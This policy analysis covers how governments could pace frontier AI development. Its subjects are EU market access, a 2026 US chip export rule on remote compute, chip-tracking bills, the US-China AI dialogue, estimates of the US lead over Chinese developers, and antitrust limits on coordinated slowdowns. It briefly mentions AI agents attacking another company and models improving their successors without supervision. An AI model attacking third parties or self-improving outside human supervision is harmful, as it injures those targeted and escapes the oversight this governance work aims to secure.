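To influence a foreign company, a government has to control something the company wants, such as customers, chips or rented compute. The AI Act relies on access to customers, applying to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. But its duties mainly concern the model on sale, so this pressure works poorly on the models that companies use internally to do AI research.

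A company that sells in several countries could need an audit in each. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts an audit done under another's rules, so the company doesn't have to repeat it. The two governments would need similar standards, and each would have to trust the other's auditors to be honest.

Audit inspections provide an encouraging precedent. For years China did not let US regulators inspect the Chinese firms that audited companies listed on American stock exchanges. In 2020 Congress threatened to delist those companies. The two governments reached an agreement in 2022, and US inspectors got the access they wanted later that year. Threatening to withdraw market access can therefore secure inspections even in China, at least when Chinese companies have a lot to lose. It is less clear what the United States could offer in return for inspecting a Chinese AI laboratory.

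Controls on chips and cloud services work earlier, because they can stop a developer from training a model at all. The United States has the most influence here, through Nvidia and the other American firms in the supply chain, but only as long as foreign developers need American technology.

### The rule of November 16

US export controls long had a large gap. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could rent one in Malaysia, because the Commerce Department did not treat cloud computing as an export. On November 16, 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, effective three days later, to close much of this gap.

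The rule regulates chips rather than the rental of compute. A supplier needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of compute to a company based in China or another restricted country. The same applies if the company is based elsewhere but its ultimate parent is in such a country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models on behalf of restricted companies. A Chinese developer therefore could not avoid the rule simply by having a foreign contractor rent the chips.

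The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750.

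At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, but more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The rule should therefore make it hard to rent enough compute in one place for a frontier training run. It does less to stop experiments, because it applies only to a single data center or to linked ones that share work. A developer might stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of 20 unconnected providers, and could then run many separate trials on the 14,000 chips.

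Suppliers cannot easily claim that they didn't know who a data center's customers were. The bureau expects them to keep records of how each data center checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data center refuses to provide this information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule can also apply to chips a data center already has. If their owner later starts renting them to a restricted company above the limit, the owner needs a license. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Officials will decide applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

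The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the United States sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt but must report every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule also removes a never-enforced Biden-era control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. US export law now restricts chips much more closely than the models trained on them.

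In practice, the rule will create part of CFG's proposed compute registry, the verified records of who rents large numbers of chips. But each company will keep its own records to satisfy the US government, and nobody will combine them to find a customer who has rented from 20 providers.

The day before Commerce released the rule, the State Department announced a declaration by members of Pax Silica, a US-led group formed in December 2025 to protect technology supply chains. The nine other signatories were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA (2026). Japan and South Korea are important to chip production, but so are Taiwan and the Netherlands, which did not sign. Even close partners do not write the rules they help enforce.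 Singapore and the Emirates signed the declaration, and the rule released the next day included them among the places that needed new licenses.

### The bills on chip tracking and remote access

In early December, Congress was close to making chip tracking compulsory. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding three bills to the annual defense bill on December 3, and he was the last lawmaker who had to agree to the addition. Both chambers still had to vote on the defense bill, but it has passed every year for half a century, so the three bills would probably become law.

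- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or some way of monitoring inventory. The version that passed a House committee would also make chip companies report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.
- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and comparable ones to China. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version with a permanent one. It also contains provisions on remote access.
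- The Match Act would have the government negotiate with allies over sales of chip-making equipment to China and then impose American controls on foreign suppliers.

The Trump administration had given lawmakers technical advice on the bills but had not endorsed them by November 11, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department license and penalize the rental itself. That would give the November rule a firmer legal basis and might cover rentals of chips that are never transferred. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November (Mint, *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*).

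Nvidia has started to act before any of these bills becomes law. It told customers it would not supply companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. On November 30, it announced that smaller cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show US government auditors where chips are. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The change suggests a lack of political pressure was a larger obstacle than engineering, though nobody has yet shown that the software works against an owner who tries to falsify a chip's location.

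Enforcement will also depend on politics. According to press reports that Lau and colleagues cite, Commerce officials spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It restricted exports to Megaspeed only on November 23, 2026, after the case became a national scandal. A foreign government could reasonably doubt that a system run this way would treat companies equally.

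### Tracking for one side and a register for both

A system that tracks exported chips for the US government could use the same hardware as an international register, but its purpose is to keep chips from China. An international register would let the United States and China check each other's chips, so it would have to cover data centers in Texas as well as Guizhou. China would also need some assurance that declaring a chip would not lead the United States to seize it or cut off its supplier.

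American tracking could help create such a register. Once chips can report their location and cloud companies routinely check their customers, an international body could build on these practices. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Other governments could collect the same information in the same format.

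But the purpose of the tracking makes trust harder to build. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI risks, the Chinese delegation quickly turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told the newspaper that China naturally sees any American proposal for limits "as being a trap." Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the latest chip restrictions threaten the improvement in relations.

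The controls may also reduce the share of chips that a tracking system covers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy under license because it was building up its own chip industry. American tracking would not cover Chinese-made chips. Owners of smuggled chips would have an even stronger reason to stay out of a register that the United States could read.

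American tracking makes a shared register technically easier but politically harder, and politics is currently the greater obstacle. To reduce the conflict, an international body could hold the register's data separately from the American system, and member states could agree not to use it for export enforcement. They could also offer an amnesty for smuggled chips that owners declared by a certain date. The United States would dislike rewarding smugglers, but without an amnesty, roughly a third of China's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, might stay unregistered.

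### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have mostly agreed only to talk. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Discussion of an emergency channel for AI resumed before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries.

Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials on September 20. The proposal did not include export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that week, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue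 amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence."

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be the part of the dialogue most relevant to self-improvement. If both countries used similar tests, they could later agree on which results should trigger a limit.

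Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice. The Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was more general.

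Nothing either side reported from Shenzhen limits AI research, records chips or requires an evaluation. The military understanding could still be valuable, but a company could fully comply with it while its models built their successors without supervision.

The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the United States and China were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, as VOA reported. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and they will probably need technical staff to assess reports.

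The United States lacks the first of these because, by IFP's reading, the California and New York laws would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead, the US government might have had no report to pass on. A national reporting law such as the FRONTIER Act would therefore help the channel more than another summit would.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official also quoted by VOA, thinks the two countries may not be able to achieve much more than the September results for now. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any limit harder to negotiate. Trump and Xi could try again in mid-December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

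### If China stays out

Some rules would work without China. An evaluation before each self-improvement cycle would still catch faults in American models, and audited accounts would still show how American companies use their chips. A permanent worldwide cap would not work without China, because the most advanced developer outside the cap would eventually overtake everyone inside. For a limited slowdown, the main question is how soon that would happen.

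ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not closely follow American work. It calls this "drafting," after cyclists who ride behind others to save energy. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that American companies have already proven, and buy training data later and more cheaply. If US progress slowed, they would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

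The first figure comes from Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The second builds on work by IFP. The leading US companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese counterparts, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how AI capabilities have grown with compute, IFP estimates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, based partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

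These figures give a rough estimate of how much pacing would shorten the American lead. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, the lead in months is about 12 × ln R / ln 13, where R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Suppose US companies cut capabilities work from 66% of their compute to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, while Chinese companies changed nothing. R would fall from 16 to about 4.8, and the lead before distillation would fall from 13 months to a little over seven.

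The remaining lead would depend on how distillation works. The United States would stay nearly four months ahead if distillation always closed half of the gap, but about one month ahead if it always gave China 6.5 months. Compute has diminishing returns, so cutting 70% of it reduces the lead by much less than 70%, as ChinaTalk argues. But the calculation treats the cut as a one-time loss. Slower research would keep reducing the US lead each year, except to the extent that it also slowed China.

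A complete US halt would be riskier. Chinese companies would reach the level at which American companies stopped after six or seven months if following the Americans sped them up all the way, or after 13 or 14 months if it did not help at all. Scher and colleagues' estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US pause is therefore at the pessimistic end of this range. If China did not slow down, Amodei's 60-day waits, taken twice a year, would use up a lead of six and a half months in about 20 months.

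ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without necessarily losing its lead, but the evidence is too weak to rely on. IFP estimated the value of distillation from few experiments. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, while American companies often keep their best models internal for months, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead. If that is right, and China would be only 13 or 14 months behind without drafting, drafting is worth closer to five months than seven. Yet ChinaTalk suspects that drafting is worth more than 6.5 months, which would put China at least 15 months behind without it, so the two headline figures do not fit both adjustments.

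The average gap may also overstate China's lag in the skill that matters most for AI self-improvement. China appears closest to the United States in AI agents that write code, and most AI research is software work. In one set of copying campaigns that Anthropic disclosed, a Chinese company focused on such agents accounted for about 13 million of 16 million exchanges with Claude. If a Chinese model became good enough to do AI research, China would also have less need to follow American work. The estimate is based on China's progress so far, and automated research could change that pattern.

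American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defenses have reduced the data copiers collect by 90–99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. If the defenses hold, China should fall further behind. But a US slowdown would then do less to slow China, because Chinese companies would be working more independently.

A weaker objection to the estimate is that Chinese companies are good at getting more from fewer chips. They are, but ChinaTalk cites an argument by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that there is little reason for companies with less compute to find better algorithms faster than companies that can run more experiments. The November 16 rule may also widen the compute gap by cutting off some of the chips that Chinese companies rent. On these figures, the United States could probably accept a delay of a few months, but not an open-ended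 one.

An international system could more easily function for a while without China than without the United States. Most frontier developers are American, and so is the company that designs most of the advanced chips. If the United States didn't join, other governments could still regulate models sold in their own markets, but they would have little control over the research that produces them.

### When companies agree to slow down together

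Companies could try to coordinate a slowdown without waiting for governments, but an agreement between competitors to produce less is a classic antitrust violation. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Whether a pacing agreement would violate it depends largely on which of two tests a court applies, according to Holland & Knight's analysis of such agreements.

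Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal in themselves, and a concern for safety would probably not make them legal. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason," which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint safety project that included some limits might get this more favorable treatment. But courts mainly consider benefits to competition, so a lower risk of losing control of AI might still count for little.

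The antitrust risk of an agreement between AI companies depends on both its wording and its substance. A promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to cut capabilities research to 20% of their compute would look like a limit on output. A promise to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own schedule, would carry much less legal risk but would not guarantee any slowdown. Companies that violate antitrust law can face criminal fines, their executives can go to prison, and private parties who sue successfully can collect three times their losses. An existing US law on joint research ensures that courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit those damages, but it does not permit rivals to agree to slow down.

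Each company can still act alone. Anthropic's decision to delay a training run needs no agreement with anyone, and neither does admitting embedded evaluators. Announcing such a step and inviting others to follow is riskier, since a court could treat a pattern of public signals and matching responses as evidence of an agreement. The regular meetings promised in the White House accord also need care, because six large companies meeting to write safety standards could easily start discussing release dates.

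Congress could remove most of the domestic antitrust risk by requiring the slowdown or by passing an exemption for agreements that a government agency supervises. A promise by the current administration not to prosecute would protect companies less, because it would not stop private lawsuits or bind the next administration. An American exemption would not apply abroad. The EU can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue for agreements that restrict competition in Europe, wherever the agreements are made. Companies that sell worldwide would therefore need approval, or at least a clear legal basis, in each of their main markets before they could safely slow down together.
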